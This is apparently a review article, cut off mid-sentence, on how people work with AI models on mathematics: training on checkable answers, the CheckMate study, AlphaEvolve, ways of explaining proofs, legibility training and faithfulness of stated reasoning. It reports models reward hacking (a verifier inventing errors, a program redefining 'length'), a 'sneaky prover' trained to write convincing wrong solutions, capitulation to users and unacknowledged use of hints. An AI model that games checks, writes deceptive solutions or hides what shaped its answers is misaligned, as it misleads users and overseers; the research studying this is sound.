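# Human-AI collaboration in mathematical reasoning: explanation, uncertainty and learning from correction

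## What a mathematical assistant is and how it works

A mathematical assistant is an AI system that a person works with over several exchanges on a piece of mathematics. The person may be a student stuck on a problem set or a researcher trying to prove something new. In a typical session, the person poses a question, the assistant gives a solution with reasons for its steps, the person objects to a step, and the assistant repairs or defends the solution. Nearly all such systems are now large language models, programs that produce text one small piece at a time. The same models can also be used for autonomous solving, in which they go from a problem statement to a result with no human input in between. In guided work, a person sets the direction, judges drafts and corrects errors while the model works.

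These models can now do research mathematics. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) counts about three famous open problems solved per year from 2015 to 2025, all without AI, and thirteen in 2026, all with AI. The year's results include disproofs of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which had stood in geometry for 80 years, and of the Jacobian conjecture in algebra, as well as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), written by seven specialists in computer-checked mathematics, calls AI "remarkably good at proving theorems, both formally and informally". It is much less clear how well a person can work with such a system: whether a reader can follow its reasons, whether its stated confidence is a useful guide to whether it is right, and whether correcting it improves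 its work.

### Informal and formal proof

A proof is a chain of steps that ends at the statement to be proved, where each step follows from definitions, known results or earlier steps. For example, to prove that the sum of two odd numbers is even, we can write the numbers as $2a+1$ and $2b+1$, where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers. Their sum is $2a+2b+2 = 2(a+b+1)$, which is twice a whole number and therefore even. If the writer drops one of the two 1s, the sum becomes $2(a+b)+1$, and the argument appears to prove that the sum is odd. Any later proof that relies on this false result is also flawed.

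Research proofs have far more places where such slips can occur. Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) describes a typical paper of 100 pages or more on partial differential equations as five or six nearly separate parts that must all come together at the end. OpenAI retracted three of the papers it released in October 2026 because of a sign error, according to Xena's formal mathematics blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Minor errors are common in published papers and usually easy to fix, according to *Constructive Analysis in the Agda Proof Assistant* (2022), and severe ones are relatively rare, though Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem contained one. But an error's seriousness becomes clear only after somebody has found it and tried to repair it.

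The argument about odd numbers is an informal proof, written in ordinary mathematical prose for readers who can fill in the steps it skips, such as the rules that allow one to reorder a sum and pull out a factor of 2. A formal proof includes every step. It is a finite list of sentences in an artificial language, and each sentence is an axiom, an assumption, or a consequence of earlier sentences by a fixed rule, so a program can check the whole list. Avigad (2019) explains in *Reliability of mathematical inference* that mathematicians have commonly held since the early twentieth century that what makes an informal proof correct is the existence of a corresponding formal one. Few wrote out the formal proof, because the labour was enormous. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest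 way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines.

Lean, the proof assistant most popular among mathematicians, combines a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs with a checker that accepts a proof only if every step follows. Its shared library, Mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, according to Hales's figures. Anyone who needs a standard inequality can cite it from Mathlib instead of proving it again. Formalisation, the translation of informal mathematics into a language like Lean, was slow human work until AI models took over much of it in 2026.

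### How a language model comes to do mathematics

Training starts with pretraining, in which developers show the model an enormous body of text, including textbooks and research papers, and have it predict each fragment from the ones before. Each error leads to a small adjustment of the model's internal numbers. The resulting base model continues text plausibly, so if a page opens like a solution, the continuation looks like a solution and is sometimes correct. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) found that a small base model answered 56% of problems correctly, averaged over three collections of mathematics problems.

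The next stage is preference training. Human raters compare answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers adjust the language model until its answers score well. This training turns a model that continues text into one that answers questions, but the model also picks up the raters' preferences. Raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), and they prefer answers that agree with them, according to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026). Both preferences are unhelpful in mathematics, where the user may be wrong.

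A further stage, reinforcement learning on checkable answers, brought a sharp rise in mathematical skill. The model receives a problem whose answer the developers already know, and it writes out several attempts. A grading program extracts the final answer $y$ from each attempt and compares it with the known answer $y^*$, often after simplifying the algebra so that $1/2$ and $0.5$ count as equal. The reward is then

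$$R(y, y^*) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y \text{ matches } y^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In a common version of the method, training makes attempts that score above their group's average more likely in future and the rest less likely. The cycle repeats over thousands of problems. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) credits this approach with taking models from poor scores to near-perfect ones in a year on competitions that grade only final answers. Its main advantage over preference training, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), is that a fixed check replaces a learned and fallible imitation of human judgement, so a wrong answer earns no reward even if it is persuasive.

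Models trained this way write out long reasoning before they answer. They may try an approach, test it on a small case, drop it and start again. The extra text takes computing time but improves accuracy, and developers can improve accuracy further by running many attempts in parallel. For the hardest problems, Shao and colleagues started with a pool of 64 candidate proofs per problem, had the model check each candidate 64 times, and let it rewrite the best ones for up to 16 rounds. With this procedure, the model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

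The last component of a mathematical assistant is its tools. An agent is a language model inside a program that carries out the commands the model writes and returns the results to it as text. The model can then run a numerical test, edit a file or submit a proof to Lean, and use the results to decide what to do next. In *The Agentic Researcher*, Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026) built such a set-up for mathematics and machine learning. The researcher supplies a question, earlier notes and any existing code. The agent asks clarifying questions and drafts a plan. Once the researcher approves the plan, the agent works alone and records each attempt in a running report. Their longest session without human intervention lasted more than 20 hours. They warn that an agent may follow an unproductive direction for too long, and that the researcher must still review the work rigorously to be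 highly certain of it.

### What a reward for right answers leaves out

The formula above uses only the model's final answer, so a clear solution, a garbled one, and one in which two mistakes cancel all get the same score if they end in the same number.

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school math problems with correctness as the only goal, then gave human contractors 45 seconds to judge each of its solutions. The model became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each question in several ways. Late in training they were largely unintelligible, though they still ended in the right answer. The contractors had reliably told good solutions from bad before the training. Afterwards they were slower and less accurate, especially on questions the model could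 not reliably solve, where a human check is worth having. They would have done better with more time, but the short limit does not easily explain why their judgments got worse.

Proofs expose a second gap, since a proof often has no final number to compare. Shao and colleagues report that models trained on final answers still frequently write invalid proofs, and that they often call flawed proofs valid even when the flaws are obvious. Their remedy was to change the reward. Mathematical experts scored sample proofs 0, 0.5 or 1, and a verifier, a model for grading proofs, learned to reproduce the scores. This first version had a hole in it: the verifier could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right low score while inventing errors that were not there. So the team trained another model to check whether the reported errors existed. The model that writes the proofs then had to assess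 its own work too, and, provided it kept to the required format, its reward became

$$R = 0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,R_{\text{self-assessment}},$$

where the second term is high only if the model's verdict on its own proof agrees with the verifier's and the flaws it lists are real. Under this rule a model that points out a genuine flaw in its own proof earns more than one that denies it. The weakness, in other words, belongs to a particular reward, and developers can choose a different one.

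A plain right-or-wrong reward encourages neither clarity nor the expression of doubt. Suppose a model has probability $p$ of being right. If it answers, its average reward is $p$; if it declines, its reward is 0. Guessing therefore has the higher average reward even at $p = 0.05$, and a lucky guess earns as much as a correct answer the model was sure of. Damani and colleagues tested how this reward affects stated confidence. They used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for a coin toss. On mathematics problems, their base model scored 0.56 and the version trained on right-or-wrong rewards scored 0.47, so the trained version's confidence was useless as a guide to which answers to believe. The model was small, and the figure may not carry over to the large systems of 2026, but the arithmetic of the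 reward does. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, add that most public tests score models in much the same way, so developers who want a high place on the leaderboards have a reason to let their models guess.

### From calculator to autonomous solving

People use these systems in very different ways. In *Human-AI Co-Creativity*, Haase and Pokutta (2024) sort digital tools into four levels by how much the tool contributes and how closely it interacts with its user. They concede that their mathematical evidence is somewhat anecdotal because the examples come from Pokutta's research.

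The lowest level is the *digital pen*, which covers e-mail, shared documents and other software that carries human ideas without adding any. The next level is the *task specialist*, which is roughly where a calculator fits. The person specifies the problem completely and the machine computes the answer. In one example, researchers wanted new Bell inequalities, which are tests that show a physical system is truly quantum. They entered the quantum state and all the parameters, a program ran on a cluster, typically for weeks, and the researchers verified the resulting inequality with straightforward calculations.

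At the third level, the *assistant*, the person describes what they want and the system finds it. The general chatbots of 2024 belong here. So does a search program that worked on an old question about how few groups of four mutual strangers a network can contain if no five people in it all know one another. The program found networks with around 800 or more nodes, a size usually beyond the reach of ad hoc methods. The *co-creator*, at the fourth and top level, contributes original ideas as an equal and argues with its user. Haase and Pokutta's nearest example was a system that received only the requirements for a certain six-colouring of the plane and found two new ones, after 30 years without significant progress on the problem. They wrote that even this system was not yet entirely at the fourth level.

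Their scale ends at equal partnership and excludes autonomous solving, in which the person no longer takes part. Zimmer and colleagues, including Pokutta, later drew up their own scale, which runs from no AI at all to an agent that works for hours or days. Even at that highest level, the researcher reads the reports and adjusts the plan. They also note that a researcher may work at different levels within one project. A level therefore describes a way of working more than a product, since the same model can be used to check an integral or to work overnight on a conjecture.

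### One exchange between a person and a model

Reduced to its parts, a single round of work looks like this:

> question → model's reasoning and tool use → answer, with reasons and a stated confidence → person's check → objection or correction → revised answer, or a defence of the old one

Explanation belongs to the third stage and makes the fourth possible, because a person who cannot follow the reasons can only accept or reject the whole answer. The written reasons may not match the reasoning that preceded them, so an explanation can be easy to read and still misdescribe how the model reached its answer. The model also states its confidence in the third stage. The person uses it to decide which lines to check in limited time, and will check the wrong ones if it is uninformative. The response to correction comes last, and the model can fail there in two opposite ways. It can keep a faulty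 step after a valid objection, or it can abandon a sound step because the person mistakenly objected to it, which puts the person's error into the proof.

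## What mathematicians ask of an assistant

The view that an assistant should communicate uncertainty, respond well to correction and give short reasons goes back to an April 2023 study, *Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions* (Collins, Jiang and colleagues, 2023). Participants talked to a model while trying to prove a theorem, then graded each of its responses. Developers at the time mostly tested models by comparing single answers with an answer key, which cannot show how a model responds when a user objects or asks a follow-up question.

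### The CheckMate study

The team built a website called CheckMate and invited volunteers, from undergraduates to professors of mathematics. Each volunteer picked one of six topics, such as linear algebra or number theory, and received undergraduate-level theorems from ProofWiki, an online collection of proofs. They worked on a different theorem with each of three OpenAI models, InstructGPT, ChatGPT and GPT-4, without knowing which model was which. They could send up to 20 messages per theorem. The team asked those who already knew a proof to imagine what help they would have wanted before they knew it.

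Before each conversation, participants rated how confident they were that they could prove the theorem alone. Afterwards they gave every response two scores from 0 to 6. On the correctness scale, 0 meant the response contained no mathematics and 6 meant it was completely correct. On the helpfulness scale, 0 meant actively harmful, 3 meant unlikely to help or hurt, and 6 meant definitely helpful. The 25 entries yielded 261 rated interactions, which the team released as the MathConverse dataset. Three co-authors also questioned GPT-4 at length: the number theorist William Hart, the formal mathematics specialist Wenda Li and the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers.

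Correctness and helpfulness had a correlation of 0.83, where 1 would mean that the two scores always rose and fell together in exact proportion. This may be partly because the same person gave both scores, and someone who distrusts a proof is likely to mark it down on both. Still, the scores sometimes differed. One GPT-4 response got 2 for correctness, meaning several critical errors, but 4 for helpfulness. It had the structure of a correct proof and named the theorem that the proof needed. Other responses were completely correct but scored only 3 for helpfulness, often because they were too long. Gowers gives the example of a network of eight points, each joined to three others. GPT-4 would typically list all the points and links, then name each point's neighbours in turn and remark that there were three.

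The team also sorted the participants' messages by type. In over 90% of opening messages, participants asked for a definition, asked a general question about the topic, pasted in the whole problem, or asked for help with a single step. People who had rarely used AI were more likely to paste in the whole problem, while experienced users more often asked for a definition or help with one step. Later messages were more varied. Participants asked what a symbol meant, why the model had taken a step, or whether it could give an example. They also corrected the model, either outright or with a pointed question. The models handled requests for definitions well but responded badly to corrections.

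### How the conversations went wrong

Some corrections led to what Collins and colleagues call "frustration cycles". The user pointed out an error, and the model apologised and then gave another answer without the correction, often several times, until the user gave up. Gowers had similar trouble when he asked for a set of at least six prime numbers whose smallest member equals the number of members. GPT-4 offered 7, 11, 13, 17, 19 and 23, which has six members instead of seven. Adding 29 would have solved the problem. When Gowers pointed out that 6 is not 7, the model at first tried to explain why no such set could exist, and after a few more rounds it still had not given a correct answer.

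Li saw the opposite failure, which researchers now call capitulation. GPT-4 had correctly treated $(\sqrt{2}-2)^2$, which is about 0.34, as positive. When Li asked whether it was sure, it apologised and said the number was 0. It returned to the right answer only when Li asked why the earlier statement had been wrong. Li guessed that preference training had caused this, because such training mostly assumes that the human is right.

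Hart's main complaint was about algebra. He asked GPT-4 to show that $1 + a^n = 2^m$ has no solutions in whole numbers when $n$ and $m$ are greater than 1. The model saw that $a$ must be odd, wrote it as $2k+1$, and expanded the power correctly as

$$a^n = 1 + 2kn + 4s$$

for some whole number $s$. It then put this expression in place of $1 + a^n$ instead of $a^n$, and so lost a 1. Hart remarks that a human reader could easily miss the slip. Asking the model to correct itself did not help, and each fresh attempt had a sound overall strategy and a new algebraic mistake.

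Participants did miss such slips. Some who doubted that they could prove a theorem alone gave a 6 to wrong responses, including one that gave a polynomial's degree as $n$ when it was clearly $n+1$. Another participant said afterwards that they had often been too lazy to check long proofs, a case of overreliance, and had noticed a false estimate only when rereading the conversation to grade it.

Based on these failures, the version published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024 suggests that models may make better assistants if they communicate uncertainty, respond well to corrections and can give a concise rationale. This inference is reasonable, but the study did not compare an assistant that stated its confidence with one that did not, so it does not show how much any of these qualities would help.

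Its sample was also small. The 25 entries may come from fewer than 25 people, because the site stored no identifiers, and only 16 entries included a full comparison of the three models. The volunteers came largely through the authors' contacts. They graded the answers themselves, including answers to problems they could not solve, so the correctness scores partly measure how convincing the models were. All three models are long obsolete, and the ways the conversations failed are more likely to apply to newer systems than any of the numbers.

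### Intentmaking and sensemaking

In CheckMate, the theorem was fixed and the conversation was short. In research, the mathematician may not know at the start exactly what to ask for. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of work with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for mathematical constructions by rewriting computer programs. The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluation function (code that scores each attempt). Language models then propose changes to the program, and the system keeps searching for versions with higher scores. A run can last several days and produce tens of thousands of programs.

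Eleven faculty members and senior researchers from US and European universities used the system for three months on their own problems in combinatorics, geometry and probability. Some rarely wrote code. Together they set up more than 2,300 experiments and published several papers on their findings. The research team interviewed them at the start and again after three or four weeks, read their messages in a channel shared with the developers, and logged every experiment.

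This study uses the term *intentmaking* for working out what one wants by trying things on the system. A user typed a rough description, and a chat assistant drafted the starting program and the evaluation function. The user then ran a quick test, looked at the scores and pictures it produced, and changed whatever was wrong before starting a long run. One participant put little thought into the first description, preferring to "see what it guessed and then try and correct it".

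Much of this work concerned scoring. One participant was looking for a small set of hyperplanes (the higher-dimensional counterparts of flat planes) that together slice every edge in a collection. The search had stalled because the score changed only when a whole hyperplane became unnecessary, so it did not show whether an attempt was getting closer. The participant suggested partial credit for slicing most of the edges, but warned that slicing 99% of them is a very different problem from slicing them all. A developer proposed a high penalty for each missed edge, which would let the search move through imperfect attempts while still favouring complete ones. The right scoring depends on the mathematician's goal, so an answer key could not have settled the question.

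*Sensemaking* means interpreting the results. Participants seldom read the programs, which could exceed a thousand lines. They looked at the curve of best scores, the objects the programs had built and pictures of those objects. When a result looked good, they had to rule out errors and decide whether it was, in one participant's words, "just a lucky configuration or an interesting new strategy". If it was a strategy, they tried to extract the idea and use it elsewhere.

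The two activities inform each other, most visibly in reward hacking, where a program gets a high score without making progress on the real problem. One program created its own list type and redefined "length" for it. A user who spots such a trick learns something about the evaluation function and can close the loophole and start again. An automated critic checked for known loopholes before launch and caught some, but new ones kept appearing during runs.

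Participants also had more ordinary complaints. They lost track of their many near-identical experiments and wanted a tree of versions. When they asked the chat assistant to change one function, it sometimes wrecked the rest of the evaluation code. The paper concludes that users need a way to discuss an idea without triggering a rewrite.

The company that makes the tool conducted this study with a small group of participants. They faced no strict limits on computing costs, which probably made them more willing to launch an experiment just to see what happened. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show that the interface led to the discoveries. AlphaEvolve suits problems where code can score an attempt, which excludes much of mathematics.

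### Surveys, logs and disclosures

In late 2025, a team that included several of the CheckMate authors asked 31 people with some experience of formalisation how much of the work they would like to hand over to AI. In *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows*, Collins, Frieder and colleagues (2026) report that 27 gave usable answers about how they wanted to work in future. Nineteen of them wanted AI to automate core parts of formalisation, but only 11 mentioned a role for it in discovering proofs. Eighteen wanted to keep high-level creative or strategic control, and four wanted no AI at all. The most common frustration was unreliability, reported by 73% of those who used AI at least sometimes.

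The same team had watched seven people formalise six short proofs in Lean in mid-2025, three proofs with any AI tools they liked and three without. Access to AI tools raised the chance of a correct result by 30 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 10 to 50, and had no clear effect on the time taken. Five of the seven wrote most of the formal proof themselves and used AI to complete lines or find lemmas. The one who left most of the work to AI had little experience and solved only one problem. A sample of seven is weak evidence about which way of working is best. Both studies also predate the wide use of agents that can write and test a formal proof by themselves, so the wish for control may partly reflect how unreliable the tools were then.

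*New lower bounds for the degree/diameter problem* (2026) documents one user's work with ChatGPT on how large a network can be when each point has a limited number of links and any two points are only a few steps apart. Unlike in the CheckMate conversations, most of the user's messages contained no mathematics. The user asked the model to continue its search 44 times. In 31 of those requests, the user wrote something like "please continue" and added no mathematical idea or instruction. In the other 13, the user added, changed or relaxed a constraint. The user also set the goals and asked for explanations.

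It is only one log, and messages record only part of what a person is doing. *What the submission does not show* (2026), which analyses 429 mathematical prompts by students, points out that a prompt does not record the user's goal, how they judged the previous response, or what they thought about between messages. Someone who types "please continue" may have spent an hour checking the last answer or not read it at all.

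In *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, Jin, Ke and Sui (2026) recorded what authors said about using AI in 32,944 mathematics papers posted online between March and August 2026. The share that disclosed a substantive mathematical contribution from AI rose from 1.39% in March to 14.09% in August. Help with language and formatting was the most common use, in 2,108 papers. AI helped construct proofs in 1,225 papers and helped formulate the problem in only 146. That fits the survey respondents' wish to keep control of the direction, although authors may simply be less likely to mention where a question came from. A language model did the classifying, and the method cannot detect undisclosed use.

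Published accounts also overrepresent people for whom AI worked. *AI co-mathematician* (2026), which presents successful uses of another Google DeepMind system, notes that other early users found it less effective for their work.

### Which of the 2023 demands remain

The models of late 2026 rarely make algebra mistakes like the one Hart found in GPT-4, though the sign error behind OpenAI's three retractions shows that such slips still happen. Mathematicians still need to know where a model may be wrong. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) collects reports from late 2025 of mathematicians obtaining new results with AI. One pair of researchers judged about 80% of ChatGPT's arguments incorrect, and another researcher found that GPT-5 had skipped details that sometimes took days to fill in. Newer models do better, but *Banach lattices and phase retrieval* (2026), a case study from August,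 still advises checking every AI-generated argument line by line, or preferably in Lean. If anything, stating confidence becomes more useful as errors become rarer and harder to find. Where code or Lean can check the result, much of the remaining doubt is about whether the user asked for the right thing, as the AlphaEvolve participants discovered.

There is less evidence on correction. *Accelerating mathematical research with language models* (2025) describes how GPT-5-pro suggested the key conjecture and proved some lemmas for a problem in convex analysis, but needed careful supervision to correct its mistakes. So mathematicians were still correcting models two years after CheckMate. None of these later studies counted how often a correction worked. In AlphaEvolve, the user mostly corrects the evaluation function rather than the answer.

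Mathematicians increasingly want concise reasons from an assistant. In 2023, participants wanted to know why a model had taken a particular step. By 2026, mathematicians could receive a long and correct proof and still not see why the theorem was true. *Banach lattices and phase retrieval* calls reading pages of model text exhausting, and reports that morale rose among colleagues who used Lean, partly because they could share results they knew to be correct. But checking a proof in Lean does not explain why the theorem is true. Boldt (2026), in *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations*, argues that human authors who publish results obtained with language models have a duty to invent intuitive explanations for them. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, Terence Tao expects bottlenecks not only in checking results but also in explaining them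 and in helping the community absorb them. An assistant that could explain its own proofs well would take over some of that work.

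## How an assistant explains a proof

People who ask an assistant to explain a proof may want the proof itself, in enough detail to check it. They may want to know why the argument takes a particular step, which a correct proof doesn't have to explain. Or they may want to know how the model found the proof, including what it tried first and where the main idea came from.

### One theorem, explained several ways

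A bare derivation can prove that $n^3-n$ is divisible by 6 for every whole number $n$ just by checking every case. Dividing $n$ by 6 leaves a remainder $r$ between 0 and 5, and $n^3-n$ leaves the same remainder as $r^3-r$. The six possible values of $r^3-r$ are 0, 0, 6, 24, 60 and 120, all multiples of 6. This proof is complete and takes a minute to check, but it doesn't explain why 6 comes up.

A reasoned outline gives the purpose of each step:

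1. A number divisible by both 2 and 3 is divisible by 6, because 2 and 3 have no common factor. So we can deal with 2 and 3 separately.
2. It is easier to see what divides a product than what divides a difference, so we factor: $n^3-n=(n-1)\,n\,(n+1)$.
3. These factors are three consecutive whole numbers, so at least one is even and exactly one is a multiple of 3.

This version is better for a student who has to prove something similar, because steps 1 and 2 are useful in many other problems. The intuition is even shorter. Every second whole number is even and every third is a multiple of 3, so any three in a row include an even number and a multiple of 3. This is easy to remember and suggests further results, for example that the product of four consecutive whole numbers is divisible by 24.

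A reader can't tell from a proof how the model found the argument. The model may have computed the first few values and noticed a pattern, recalled a textbook exercise, or followed a hint in the question, and it could have written the same proof in each case.

Users ask for reasons and intuition as well as proofs. In the CheckMate study, one participant asked GPT-4, "What is the intuition behind the proof of this statement?" Collins and colleagues report that the reply got the top rating for helpfulness.

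Unless asked to do otherwise, models tend to argue from first principles. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*, using only what came earlier in the book. About 40% of the models' citations were to definitions and axioms, compared with 13% in a classic English translation. The models' proofs were also longer, with averages ranging from 375 words for GPT-6 Astra to 702 for Fable, compared with 314 in the translation. Part of the gap arises because the models had to list everything they used, while Euclid often leaves an axiom unstated. About 68% of Opus's proofs followed Euclid's approach and differed only in the level of detail. Li and colleagues suspect that this style contributes to mathematicians' difficulty in interpreting AI proofs, but they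 did not test readers.

### Ways of giving reasons

The simplest method is to wait until the reader asks. *MathCoPilot* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a research assistant whose user can ask "why did you apply induction here?" and get both the formal effect of the step and the intuition behind it. However, readers have to know what to ask. In a study reported in *Explorable Proofs* (Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues, 2026), 16 computer science students had 15 minutes to study two related proofs and could ask the chatbot Gemini questions. They asked 2.8 questions on average, and one student asked none. Of the 44 questions, 18 requested a numerical example and 17 requested a description or explanation of the proof. Only nine concerned the proof's structure, such as why it needed a certain assumption.

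An assistant can also present a proof as an outline that the reader can expand. The mathematics educator Uri Leron proposed "structured proofs" of this kind in 1983. The top level gives the main ideas, each lower level shows how to carry them out, and short passages between levels explain why the proof takes the approach it does. For $n^3-n$, the top level might be only "factor the expression, then show that 2 and 3 both divide it". A reader who doubts the part about 3 can expand that part and skip the rest.

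The evidence that structured proofs help readers is mixed. In *Comprehending Structured Proofs*, Fuller, Weber and colleagues (2014) tested human-written examples on undergraduates. Students who read a structured proof were better at picking out a good summary than those who read an ordinary one. They did somewhat worse at explaining how the proof justified its claims, applying its ideas elsewhere and illustrating them with an example, though most of these differences were not statistically significant. In interviews, many students complained that the structured proofs "jumped around". An assistant that expands each detail in place might avoid some of this jumping.

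An editable plan connects the parts of an outline to formal code. MathCoPilot draws the plan as a flowchart and writes a matching skeleton in Lean. For our theorem the skeleton could look like this:

```
theorem six_divides (n : ℤ) : 6 ∣ n^3 - n := by
  have factored : n^3 - n = (n-1) * n * (n+1) := by ring
  have two : 2 ∣ (n-1) * n * (n+1) := by sorry
  have three : 3 ∣ (n-1) * n * (n+1) := by sorry
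  have six : 6 ∣ (n-1) * n * (n+1) := by sorry
  rw [factored]
  exact six
```

Each line that starts with `have` states a lemma, and `sorry` marks a missing proof. The user can rewrite a lemma, split it into smaller ones or ask the assistant to prove it, and Lean checks each piece as it is added. The plan shows how the parts fit together and which are finished, but not why someone would think of factoring.

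Many mathematicians cannot read Lean comfortably, so another method turns formal steps back into prose. Kambhamettu and colleagues built a system that does this for short proofs about numbers. A coding agent translates a written proof into a Lean proof that follows the same order, and a language model matches the Lean steps to the written ones. The system compares what Lean has established before and after each step to work out which facts depend on which. It then runs the Lean proof on a number the reader chooses and inserts the resulting values into a worked example beside each sentence. With $n=4$, the factoring step in our proof would read $60 = 3\cdot4\cdot5$. The reader can also choose a number that violates the theorem's assumptions and see which step fails.

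The values come from Lean, so the language model is less likely to invent them, but the matching between the Lean and written proofs can still go wrong. For the test theorem that 8 divides $n^2-1$ for every odd $n$, the written proof factored the expression into $(n+1)(n-1)$, while the Lean proof substituted $n=2k+1$. Both approaches work, but the Lean steps do not explain the written ones. On one proof in the study, the system recovered 19 of 22 dependencies. Kambhamettu and colleagues consider a wrong worked example the worst error, because its use of Lean may make readers trust it more. The formal and written proofs can also start from different assumptions. In *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers* (2025), a person therefore compares the premises and conclusion of the formal code with those of the prose.

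### Training a model to be easy to check

Developers can also train a model to write more legible solutions from the start. Kirchner and colleagues tried this in the same 2024 study. Their contractors had made nearly twice as many errors when judging solutions from a model trained only to be right as when judging less heavily optimised ones, according to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

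The proposed remedy is a game between a prover and a verifier. The prover is a large model that is instructed to play one of two roles. The *helpful prover* tries to write correct and convincing solutions, while the *sneaky prover* tries to write wrong solutions that look right. The *verifier* is a much smaller model, with roughly a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute, that scores how likely each solution is to be correct. The hope is that if a weak model can check a solution, a person in a hurry can too.

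Training goes in rounds. The verifier first learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using problems with known answers. Then the prover trains against it. For each problem the prover writes a batch of solutions in one role, and $V'$ is the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of the batch. The reward is

$$R=\begin{cases} c\,h\,V' & \text{if } V'>0\\ -1 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

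where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and $h$ is 1 in the helpful role and −1 in the sneaky role. A convincing right answer therefore earns the helpful prover a reward and costs the sneaky prover a penalty, and a convincing wrong answer does the reverse. An unconvincing solution loses a point in either role. In the next round, the verifier trains on the latest tricks, so the sneaky prover has to find new ones.

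In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. After one round, the sneaky prover claimed that 5 times 9 is 36. By the third round its arithmetic was correct, but it had made Shawna five times as old as Aliya, which made her father 75. The second error is harder to spot because the reader has to check the question to find it.

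Over the rounds, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end they judged these as well as they had judged the model's original solutions, even though the model had become much better at the problems. They also got worse at catching the sneaky prover, though Kirchner and colleagues warn that this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. Training became unstable with a verifier ten times smaller still, and a verifier as large as the prover led to solutions that were accurate but hard to follow.

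The helpful prover, trained to write legible solutions, gained only half as much accuracy as a model trained purely for correctness. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give the two models' scores as 60% and 80%. Kirchner and colleagues suspected that the gap arose because one model was doing two jobs, and suggested having one model solve the problem and another write up the solution. Kim and Lee built this by training a solver only for correctness, then leaving it unchanged and training a second model, the translator, to rewrite its solutions so that a small verifier can check them. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right, and 56.9% were still right after translation. Their version of the ordinary game reached only 22.3%, though they concede that part of this gap may arise because the ordinary prover had no space to reason before writing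 its solution.

The trade-off may therefore be avoidable, but Kim and Lee used small models from 2023 and 2024 and had no human readers. Their only evidence of better legibility is that the rewritten solutions looked shorter and more structured. Both experiments also used grade-school problems with known answers. Research conjectures have no known answers, so this training would help with them only if the clarity learned on solved problems carried over. Separating solving from rewriting also means that the readable text is no longer the reasoning that produced the answer.

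### Whether the stated reasoning is the real reasoning

An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects what produced the answer. Researchers often test this by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to one of the options. If the model switches to that option, they check its written reasoning for a statement that the hint played a part. The faithfulness rate is the share of these switches where the reasoning includes such a statement.

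*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites an earlier experiment by Chen and colleagues in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet admitted using a hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young ran a similar test on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The rate at which models admitted using the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's training predicted its rate better than its size did. The overall rate was 53.9% for hints that played on the model's tendency to agree with the user.

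Young's keyword search also found an admission in about 87.5% of the long reasoning texts that models write before answering, but in only about 28.6% of the answers. Young thinks the models systematically suppress these admissions. A simpler explanation is that answers leave out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, someone who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

These percentages are rough. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 points apart. The percentages also may not apply to proofs, because a hint can replace all the reasoning on a multiple-choice question, but a proof still needs valid steps. Logic puzzles are a closer comparison, and in a study of them by Cornish and Rogers, cited by Young, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If models behave similarly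 in mathematics, they will rarely credit a user's good idea.

Models can also give a respectable reason for departing from the task. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether models stayed true to source texts. In 65.1% of Claude Sonnet's reasoning texts, the model argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. GPT-4o's most common failure was to depart from the source without mentioning it. The models are old and the task was not mathematical, but a model could fail in either way when explaining how it found a proof.

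One might reply that mathematicians need not care, because a valid proof stays valid however the model found it. This is right about the theorem. The factoring proof for $n^3-n$ is just as good if the model copied it from a textbook and claimed to have discovered it. But users rely on much more than finished proofs. Suppose the assistant says that it tried induction, got nowhere, and then thought of factoring. In fact induction works, since

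$$\big((n+1)^3-(n+1)\big)-\big(n^3-n\big)=3n(n+1),$$

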